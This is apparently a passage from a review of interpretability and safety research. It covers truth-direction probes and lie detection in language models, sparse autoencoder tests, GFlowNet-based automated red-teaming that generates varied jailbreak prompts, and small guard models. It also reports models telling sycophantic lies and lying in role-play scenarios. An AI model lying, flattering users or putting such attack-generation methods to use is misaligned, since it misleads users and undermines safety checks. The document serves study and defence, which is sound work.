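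It is also not obvious why a system trained to predict text should separate truth from falsehood. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrate one way this can happen in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so telling the two apart improves the prediction of what comes next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later came to separate true from false along a line.

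### Why probes fail on negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions instead of one. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and six topics, some of them from Marks and Tegmark's data. They approximate a statement's activations as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false statements, and p is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and "not" reverses it.

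A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P, while negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. Whether the probe transfers depends on the product of the two:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the product is positive and the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

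In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report all three cases within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted probes at every layer and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that sorts everything backwards gets 0. Probes trained on affirmative city statements scored close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for the larger share and the probes transferred well. Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a transition between early and late layers. Marks and Tegmark had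 observed the same sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the direction separating true from false city statements was first opposite to the direction for their negations, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in that model's instruction-tuned version. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding on model size. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient, since 0.5 is chance level. They also probed only one layer in each model, layer 12 or 13 in all the smaller ones.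 The results of Poulis and colleagues change a lot around that depth, so some of these failures may come from the choice of layer.

### Probes on a model's own answers

A lie detector has to work on text that the model itself produces. Azizian and colleagues at Apple had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A second language model marked the answers as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict the mark. The probes worked on the dataset they were trained on and transferred fairly well between general-knowledge datasets, but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh did not solve this problem, and neither did a more complex probe made of sixteen small networks.

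These results may not refute Marks and Tegmark, because the two studies use different kinds of falsehood. Marks and Tegmark's false statements contradict facts that the model has learned. When a model answers a biology question wrongly, it may never have learned the right answer, in which case its activations contain no representation of the truth for the probe to detect. The probe then has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between biology and arithmetic.

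A probe trained on simple statements can still help filter a model's answers, though it is far from a lie detector. Bao and colleagues tested such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about a third of the wrong ones.

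Lies should be easier to detect than mistakes, because the model has the correct information. Bürger and colleagues tested this with 26 role-play scenarios, each in a version with a reason to lie and a version without. In one, an estate agent must sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about pests. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, their own method, which uses t_G, was 93.8% accurate. The plain difference in means reached 90.5%, logistic regression 79% and Burns's method 73%, although all four were trained only on simple factual statements. This is the best result for lie detection in this line of work, and good evidence for Marks and Tegmark's choice of probe. The test was small, however, and Bürger sorted the replies by hand and left the ambiguous ones out of the score. Most of the lies presumably came from the scenarios with a motive, so the lies and truthful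 replies also differed in their prompts.

### Harder statements and other kinds of lying

Probes also become less accurate as statements differ more from their training data. Poulis and colleagues used only statements written by researchers and varied the number of steps needed to check them. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple city statements worked on negated and combined ones but largely failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, even though these need no new geographical facts. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The harder statements are also longer, which could account for part of the drop.

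The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. The question also made some probes transfer better. Those trained on sums with two operations scored 0.96 on simple factual statements, where they had transferred only weakly without it. The experiments cover models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may be less sensitive to wording.

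In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and varied the type of truth. They wrote or adapted statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others, but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its earlier answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. The probes' AUROC on these lies was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

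This failure is harder to explain away than those on the Apple group's datasets. The model had given a different answer when no user stated an opinion, so it probably did not just lack information. Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the factual types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the raw version of the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a lie detector, since telling users what they want to hear is a common way for chat assistants to be dishonest.

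### One truth direction or many

Azizian and colleagues conclude that each task has its own truth direction, because most pairs of their probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They call such directions nearly orthogonal, but exactly orthogonal directions have a similarity of 0, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically be within about 0.02 of that. Values approaching 0.5 would therefore indicate a good deal of shared structure.

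Ordinary cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether two probes sort statements alike, because it counts activations that hardly vary as much as those that vary a lot. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Two hypothetical probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes will sort most statements the same way. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The failures of transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured remain valid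 because they don't depend on cosines.

Ying and colleagues propose that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one type of truth picks up a mixture of them. A probe trained on all their datasets together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on every one. After removing four such general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that worked for one type of truth and hardly at all for the others. This is strong evidence for specific directions, but the evidence for a general one is weaker, because a probe trained on everything may add several specific directions together. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. A general direction should also work on types of lie that were absent from the training data, but probes trained without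 sycophantic lies have so far failed to detect them.

### What outside groups have confirmed

The finding that a linear probe can separate simple true and false statements has held up very well. Bürger and colleagues reproduced it in Gemma and Mistral models as well as Llama, and with statements translated into German. Alain and Bengio's early work with untrained networks showed the need for a control, which Bao and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes on statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58 there, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so the separation comes from training. The difference-in-means probe has also done well in other researchers' tests. On topics absent from its training data, it reached 92.2% accuracy in Bürger and colleagues' tests, slightly below logistic regression's 94.6%, and it was far better than logistic regression on the role-play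 lies.

The causal claim has had much less testing. Bürger and colleagues left interventions to future work, and neither Bao's group nor Poulis and colleagues examined whether the directions affect what a model writes. Ying and colleagues came closest to testing it. They shifted activations along the directions they had found and measured the model's confidence in correct answers. Directions specific to one type of truth raised that confidence, while the general direction slightly lowered it. This is hard to reconcile with Marks and Tegmark's results, in which a direction found using statements about cities also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but they had asked the model to label a statement rather than answer a question. Testing both kinds of direction on the original labelling task would show whether the task or the directions explain the difference.

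## Tests of sparse autoencoders by Tegmark's group

A linear probe can find only what a researcher has already thought of and labelled, such as latitude or truth. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so researchers hope to use them to list a model's features (the separate pieces of information in its activations), including ones nobody thought to look for.

Tegmark's group joined this agenda after other laboratories had established it. The group first used sparse autoencoders to search for new kinds of feature, then studied the method's errors. In 2025, the group and researchers from Google DeepMind published a large test of the method's usefulness. The results were mostly bad, and DeepMind moved its effort to other work.

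### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. It turns the activations x into a list h of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then turns h back into an approximation x̂. Training makes

‖x − x̂‖² + S(h)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using features, often a fixed price for each one that isn't zero. Some designs have no charge and simply keep the k largest values.

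In an invented example, a model has two activations and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (3, 4) from the first two features, with values 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with value 5. If each active feature adds a penalty of 1, using the third alone gives a lower penalty. For the activations (3.1, 4), it would still use only the third feature, now at 5.06, leaving a squared error of 0.0064.

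In 2023, Anthropic and, separately, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues showed that many features found this way have a meaning people can understand. Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on them. The team worked on better designs, as in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), and released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of trained autoencoders. By 2024, sparse autoencoders were the leading method in interpretability.

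### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need two or more dimensions at once. Many researchers had assumed that every feature is a single direction, with the position along it representing how strongly something is present.

A pair of coordinates doesn't count if it is really two features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. A circle passes this test. If day d of the week sits at

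(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

then knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the second, and turning the axes doesn't make the two independent.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. Each feature in an autoencoder is a single direction, so it should take several similar ones to cover a circle. The team therefore grouped features that point in similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, a small early language model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B.

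They tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is", which require modular arithmetic because counting starts again after seven days. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give.

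They then moved the models' activations around the circle. For example, in a question asking which day is two days after Monday, they could put the circular part of the activations at Thursday's position and set the rest to its average over all the questions. A model that uses the circle should then answer Saturday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a question about the substituted day, which is good evidence that the models use the circle to represent the day when they calculate the answer.

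*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found the same circles in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model did not work out its answer by moving around them. Asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model gave the matching sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The circle for the answer appeared only around layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two numbers at layer 18.

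This weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the weekday and month circles are the basic units of the computation. Their broader point still holds, because the addition itself uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, since "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but found it small. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues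 conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. Weekdays are an easy case for that conclusion because there are only seven, and it may not hold for something like colour.

The assumption of linear features was that each feature is one direction and that activations are a sum of a few features. Engels and colleagues dropped the first part and kept the second, so a feature may now occupy a plane or a space with slightly more dimensions. Other groups have taken this up. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how autoencoders represent features that form curved shapes. They show that a small group of autoencoder features can span the whole shape, or many can each cover a short stretch of it. In the second case, someone who reads the autoencoder features one at a time could easily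 miss the shape.

### Unexplained error and dense features

Sparse autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder, x − x̂, where x is the original activation and x̂ its reconstruction, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Linear functions of the original activations predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the remainder's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variation in the remainder itself. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

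The part of the reconstruction error that no linear function could predict is more worrying. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided they used the same number of features per token. If that trend continues, building bigger autoencoders will not get rid of it. When the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, this part also raised the model's prediction error in proportion to its size.

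Some features are active far too often, on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense features were accidents of training. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions spanned by the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder did learn dense features, so the cause lies in the language model's activations. Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, as if the autoencoder were using two features to represent one line. Some track a word's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others track how uncertain the model is about the next word.

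This result was more favourable to sparse autoencoders, but it also showed a problem for the people who use them. Dense features, which are active nearly all the time, carry real information, but an autoencoder that penalises active features is badly suited to representing them.

### The sparse probing study

None of this work could settle whether autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts to compare with. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether the method improves performance on a practical task, probing. If autoencoder features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less likely to learn noise than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

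The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. They did most of the work on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the two answers, and fitted a logistic regression to those features.

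Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. A researcher who tries enough autoencoders will find one that wins by luck. To account for this, they asked whether a practitioner who picks the best method for each dataset using validation data would get better test results with autoencoder probes among the options. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly.

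The researchers had expected autoencoders to help mainly under difficult conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without them | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples with the answer "yes" | Best method with and without them | No average gain |
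| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One such probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test examples | One such probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so could not be used to choose a method.

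One feature that failed under distribution shift had a label suggesting that it represented living rooms. It could tell almost perfectly whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature detected something closer to an English expression than to the concept of a living room.

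Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for uses where interpretable features might matter more than accuracy. One feature exposed errors in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another feature revealed that the ChatGPT texts in a dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries. But the first feature alone classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels, which is the study's strongest result for autoencoders.

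Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Its researchers took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the competing probes a better way to combine information across tokens, and the rate fell to 8.7%. In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted autoencoders to win.

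The study is broad and its comparisons are unusually fair, but probing is only one use of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only a little. They present the work as one careful piece of evidence, not as a case against sparse autoencoders in general.

### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, based it first on the team's own experiments, which tested whether probes could recognise harmful requests. They trained the probes on some kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards) and tested them on others.

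Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Single autoencoder features could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues call these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They then cite the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering them. So the study was one of several reasons for DeepMind's decision.

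The influence came partly from inside DeepMind, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the study and the statement. Nanda was the study's main senior author, while Tegmark advised and helped edit the paper. Kantamneni and Engels, who led the work, were at MIT and did it through a training programme for alignment researchers in which Nanda was a mentor. Tegmark should not be personally credited with changing DeepMind's course. But his group was already working on the same problem as DeepMind, using the same tools, which gave it the expertise to run a test that a leading laboratory took seriously.

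### Replies from defenders and the position in 2026

In a discussion of DeepMind's statement, Samuel Marks, Tegmark's co-author on the truth experiments, objected that sparse probing tests the wrong claim. He argued that even if autoencoders split activations perfectly into human concepts, probes restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better. He also sees a linear probe used only as a classifier as an alternative to interpretability, so he thinks its success should lower expectations of the whole field, not just of autoencoders.

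Marks thinks sparse autoencoders are more promising where nobody has the labelled data that a probe needs. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies relies on gender. A researcher can use sparse autoencoders to find the features related to gender and switch them off, without a dataset that separates gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had also worked well in this example, which made the result less impressive than he had thought.

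Another commenter pointed out that the comparison favours linear probes. An autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, while researchers train the probe on the exact human concept they will test. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case an autoencoder that accurately captured the model's concept would score lower.

Nanda replied that many results together had changed his mind, including the method's known defects and the scarcity of convincing applications. He would have accepted probes that performed nearly as well as the linear ones, but thought so large a gap meant the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is sound on the theory, but Nanda's answer is stronger on the practical question. Laboratories justify the method by its usefulness, so it should help with a task as important as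 detecting harmful requests.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. One researcher in the discussion compared autoencoders to clustering, as a way to make partial sense of data and generate hypotheses, and no longer expected them to reveal a model's "true" concepts. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way. Smith and colleagues also kept autoencoders as a tool. They had used them to discover that all the questions in their data were harmless and all the harmful requests were instructions.

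Sparse autoencoders are still widely used in 2026, according to Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers have also applied them beyond language models. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses them to break up the vectors that represent places on Earth in other models.

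## Experimental safety work by Bengio's group

Tegmark's group studied interpretability with methods that researchers in that field already used. Bengio's collaborators also worked on safety problems that others had defined, but for red-teaming they used a method from Bengio's earlier research, the generative flow network (GFlowNet).

An experiment counts as the group's own if Bengio is an author, someone from Mila or LawZero led the work, and the paper reports measurements on models. At least three papers from 2024 to 2026 qualify. Two are on red-teaming, and their lead authors came to Mila as interns from KAIST, a South Korean university. The third, from LawZero, tests whether language models can detect changes to their own activations. LawZero's research page lists two other papers, neither of which is experimental.

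### Why sampling in proportion to reward gives variety

Red-teaming by hand is slow, so in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues automated it. They trained one language model to write test prompts for another and rewarded the first when a classifier judged the second's reply harmful. But ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so it does little to push the model toward different prompts once it has found one that works. To repair a model, developers need to find as many of its weaknesses as they can.

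Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used a GFlowNet to get more variety. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had introduced GFlowNets in 2021 as a way to generate diverse candidates, and researchers had since applied them to problems such as designing biological sequences. A GFlowNet learns to produce each output x with probability

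p(x) = R(x) / Z

where R(x) is the reward for x and Z is the sum of the rewards for all possible outputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only four possible test prompts, with rewards of 10, 9, 9 and 2. Z is then 30, and the GFlowNet produces them 33%, 30%, 30% and 7% of the time. A system that maximises reward would produce the first one every time and miss two weaknesses that are nearly as serious.

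Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible sentence, so the training procedure learns an estimate of Z along with the model. It makes

(log [Z p(x) / R(x)])²

as small as possible. This is zero when p(x) equals R(x)/Z. If the prompt with a reward of 10 currently appears 60% of the time, the ratio inside the logarithm is 30 × 0.6 / 10 = 1.8, and training makes that prompt less common even though it has the highest reward. If a prompt with a reward of 9 appears only 3% of the time, the ratio is 0.1, and training makes it more common.

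The principle was not unique to Bengio's group. Lee and colleagues note that for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which other researchers had developed by 2017.

The method is also sensitive to a parameter β, which controls how strongly the reward favours the highest-scoring prompts by raising the harm score to the power 1/β. If two prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second when β is 1, other things being equal, but about 58 times as likely when β is 0.1. A small β therefore makes the sampler behave almost like a maximiser, while a large one produces many prompts that fail to elicit harmful responses. Lee and colleagues found it hard to choose a β that avoided both problems, so they added a second stage. They retrained the original model on the successful prompts the GFlowNet had found, giving each one equal weight.

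### Results of the red-teaming experiments

Lee and colleagues trained each method against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, and then tried the resulting prompts on ten other models. These are the shares of prompts that drew a harmful reply:

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reward alone | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% on all |
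| Prompting a model with five examples | 18% | 8% to 27% |
| GFlowNet alone | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet and retraining | 85% | 23% to 77% |

The maximising method in the first row found little more than one prompt, which worked very well on Gemma and on only one other model. The GFlowNet alone had a lower success rate than five-example prompting on Gemma and on nine of the ten other models. Most of the improvement came with the retraining stage, but that stage needs good prompts to train on. In a separate test against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet collected 9,021 usable prompts, while reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus collected none.

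Lee and colleagues then tested whether the prompts could make a model safer. They took 1,024 prompts from each method, paired them with refusals, and tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it on each set. The copy tuned on prompts from the full GFlowNet method was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods. None of the other copies withstood the full method's prompts. The tuning barely changed scores on six general benchmarks, so the model had not become safer simply by losing its ability to follow instructions.

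Lee and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama-Guard, to supply the reward and to evaluate the results, so a prompt that exploits an error in the classifier would count as a success in both training and evaluation. They acknowledge that the classifier limits the method and that harm often depends on social context.

In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), Bengio's collaborators report a further problem with the GFlowNet method, which still settles on a few easily found weaknesses. In their examples, it kept returning to requests for private information. They address this by tuning the target model during the search, so that weaknesses already found stop earning a reward and the search has to find others.

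They compared methods by the share of attack prompts that failed to draw a harmful reply, averaged over four small target models. The untuned models resisted 40% of the prompts. Tuning on prompts from reward-only reinforcement learning raised this to 81%, tuning on GFlowNet prompts to 91%, and tuning on prompts from the new method to 99.7%. More varied prompts therefore helped, although prompts from reward-only reinforcement learning already gave most of the improvement over no tuning.

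The paper's most striking claim, a gain of more than 400 times over GFlowNets, is less informative than it sounds because it compares success rates against two different models. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model tuned on GFlowNets' prompts, while GFlowNets' attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model tuned on the new method's prompts. These rates are good evidence that the new method finds a wider range of attacks, but their ratio is so large mainly because the second rate is close to zero.

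Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, have since worked on GFlowNets for red-teaming, and they share no authors with either paper. They call the approach promising but "notorious for training instability and mode collapse", which means that it often ends up producing only a few kinds of output, the fault it was meant to cure. Their version avoids estimating Z by comparing prompts in pairs. If p(x) = R(x)/Z holds for two prompts x and x′, then

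p(x) / p(x′) = R(x) / R(x′)

and Z cancels. Kwon and colleagues report more effective and more varied attacks as a result. This is real outside use of the method Bengio's group imported, along with some confirmation of its faults. No independent group appears to have repeated the safety-tuning experiment, however, and Bengio and Minsu Kim are authors of both papers that report one.

### A smaller guard model

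A guard model is a separate classifier that checks requests and replies for harmful content. Other laboratories had already built several, including Meta's Llama-Guard series, but the better ones have 7 or 8 billion parameters, too many for a phone. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) trained a guard model with 435 million parameters to imitate Llama-Guard-3. Bengio is a co-author, but researchers at KAIST and the company Theori led the work.

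Existing training data contained too narrow a range of harmful requests, so the researchers had a language model write 100,000 more. They tested the result on four public benchmarks using two scores, F1 and AUPRC. F1 is high when a guard model catches most harmful content and raises few false alarms at one chosen threshold. AUPRC summarises the same trade-off over all thresholds. Both have a maximum of 1.

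| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Small model, existing data only | 435 million | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Small model with GFlowNet examples | 435 million | 0.728 | 0.805 |
| Small model with HarmAug examples | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The small model takes less than a quarter as much computation to run as the larger ones. It beat Llama-Guard-3 on average even without the added examples, perhaps partly because one of the four benchmarks comes from the same collection as its training data. Adding the examples improved AUPRC noticeably but F1 very little.

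GFlowNets, which came from Bengio's own research, were only a comparison method in this study, and did worse than simply prompting a language model for examples. The main technique was distillation, popularized by Hinton and colleagues, in which a small model learns to copy a large one. The small guard model was also useful for red-teaming. Using it to judge replies halved the running time, and the search still found effective prompts.

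### Detecting changes to activations

Researchers studying introspection in language models test whether a model can accurately report its own internal processing. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes identify a concept he had added to its activations. Critics pointed out that the addition itself makes related words more likely. If a researcher adds the direction for "ocean" and the model answers "ocean", the answer may be a direct effect of the change rather than evidence that the model detected anything.

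Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this problem with random changes that have no meaning. Dropout sets each activation x to zero with probability p and otherwise replaces it with x/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes either 0 or 4, so its average is still 2. Gaussian noise adds a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The two differ in how much they disturb each activation:

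- Dropout: variance x² p/(1 − p)
- Gaussian noise: variance σ²

Dropout therefore has a greater effect on large activations and none on an activation of zero, while noise affects them all equally.

The researchers applied one of these changes at every layer to the tokens of a single sentence, then asked the model a question with two possible answers. They took the most probable next token as the answer, so the model could not reason in writing first. The first version of the study covered Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The updated version covers eight models and adds the Gemma, Mistral and Seed families.

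In the easiest task, models had to say which of two sentences had been changed, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Every model reached about 80% or more when the change was strong enough, and most reached 100%. As a control, the researchers changed one of two sentences but asked which was about a topic such as animals. A model that always picked the changed sentence would be right half the time, but accuracy stayed above 95% at the strengths used in the later experiments. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the explanation that the changed sentence looked less probable.

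Judging a single sentence without a comparison was harder. When there had been no change, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. When the change was strongest, most models reported it at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The models still mostly answered no when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the changes did not simply make "yes" more likely.

The most surprising claim is that some models can name the type of change without having been shown an example. In the first version of the paper, only Qwen3-32B became more accurate on both types as the changes grew stronger. The update adds Qwen3.8-27B. The effect is small under the original names, where Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout". From the weakest changes to the strongest, its accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99% on dropout and from 4.4% to 14.5% on noise. If the two are equally common,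 overall accuracy rose from 50% to about 57%. The evidence is better when the choices are "masking" and "jitter", because the model had no strong preference between those words and identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. Fifty pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", did not produce the same pattern.

Fornasiere and colleagues also gave the models labelled examples before the question. Most models improved, and three averaged more than 75% after several pairs of examples. The researchers then flipped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". A model that treats the labels as arbitrary should learn either version equally well, but both Qwen models learned the flipped version less well. When they called the changes X and Y instead, flipping the labels made much less difference to Qwen3-32B, and the direction of the difference depended on which change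 was stronger. This suggests that these two models connect the words to the changes, though nobody yet knows how.

The study draws little on Bengio's earlier methods. It uses dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, and a two-choice test from experimental psychology, but not GFlowNets or probabilistic inference. The problem came from introspection research at Anthropic and elsewhere, so the study joins existing research in both problem and method.

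### An outside test and the safety concern

Fornasiere and colleagues expected that a simple probe could tell dropout from noise, but they were puzzled by how a model could put the difference into words. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared a probe with a model's own answers on a related task in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). They gave Olmo 3 models nine sentences, added a fixed vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked the models which one it was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

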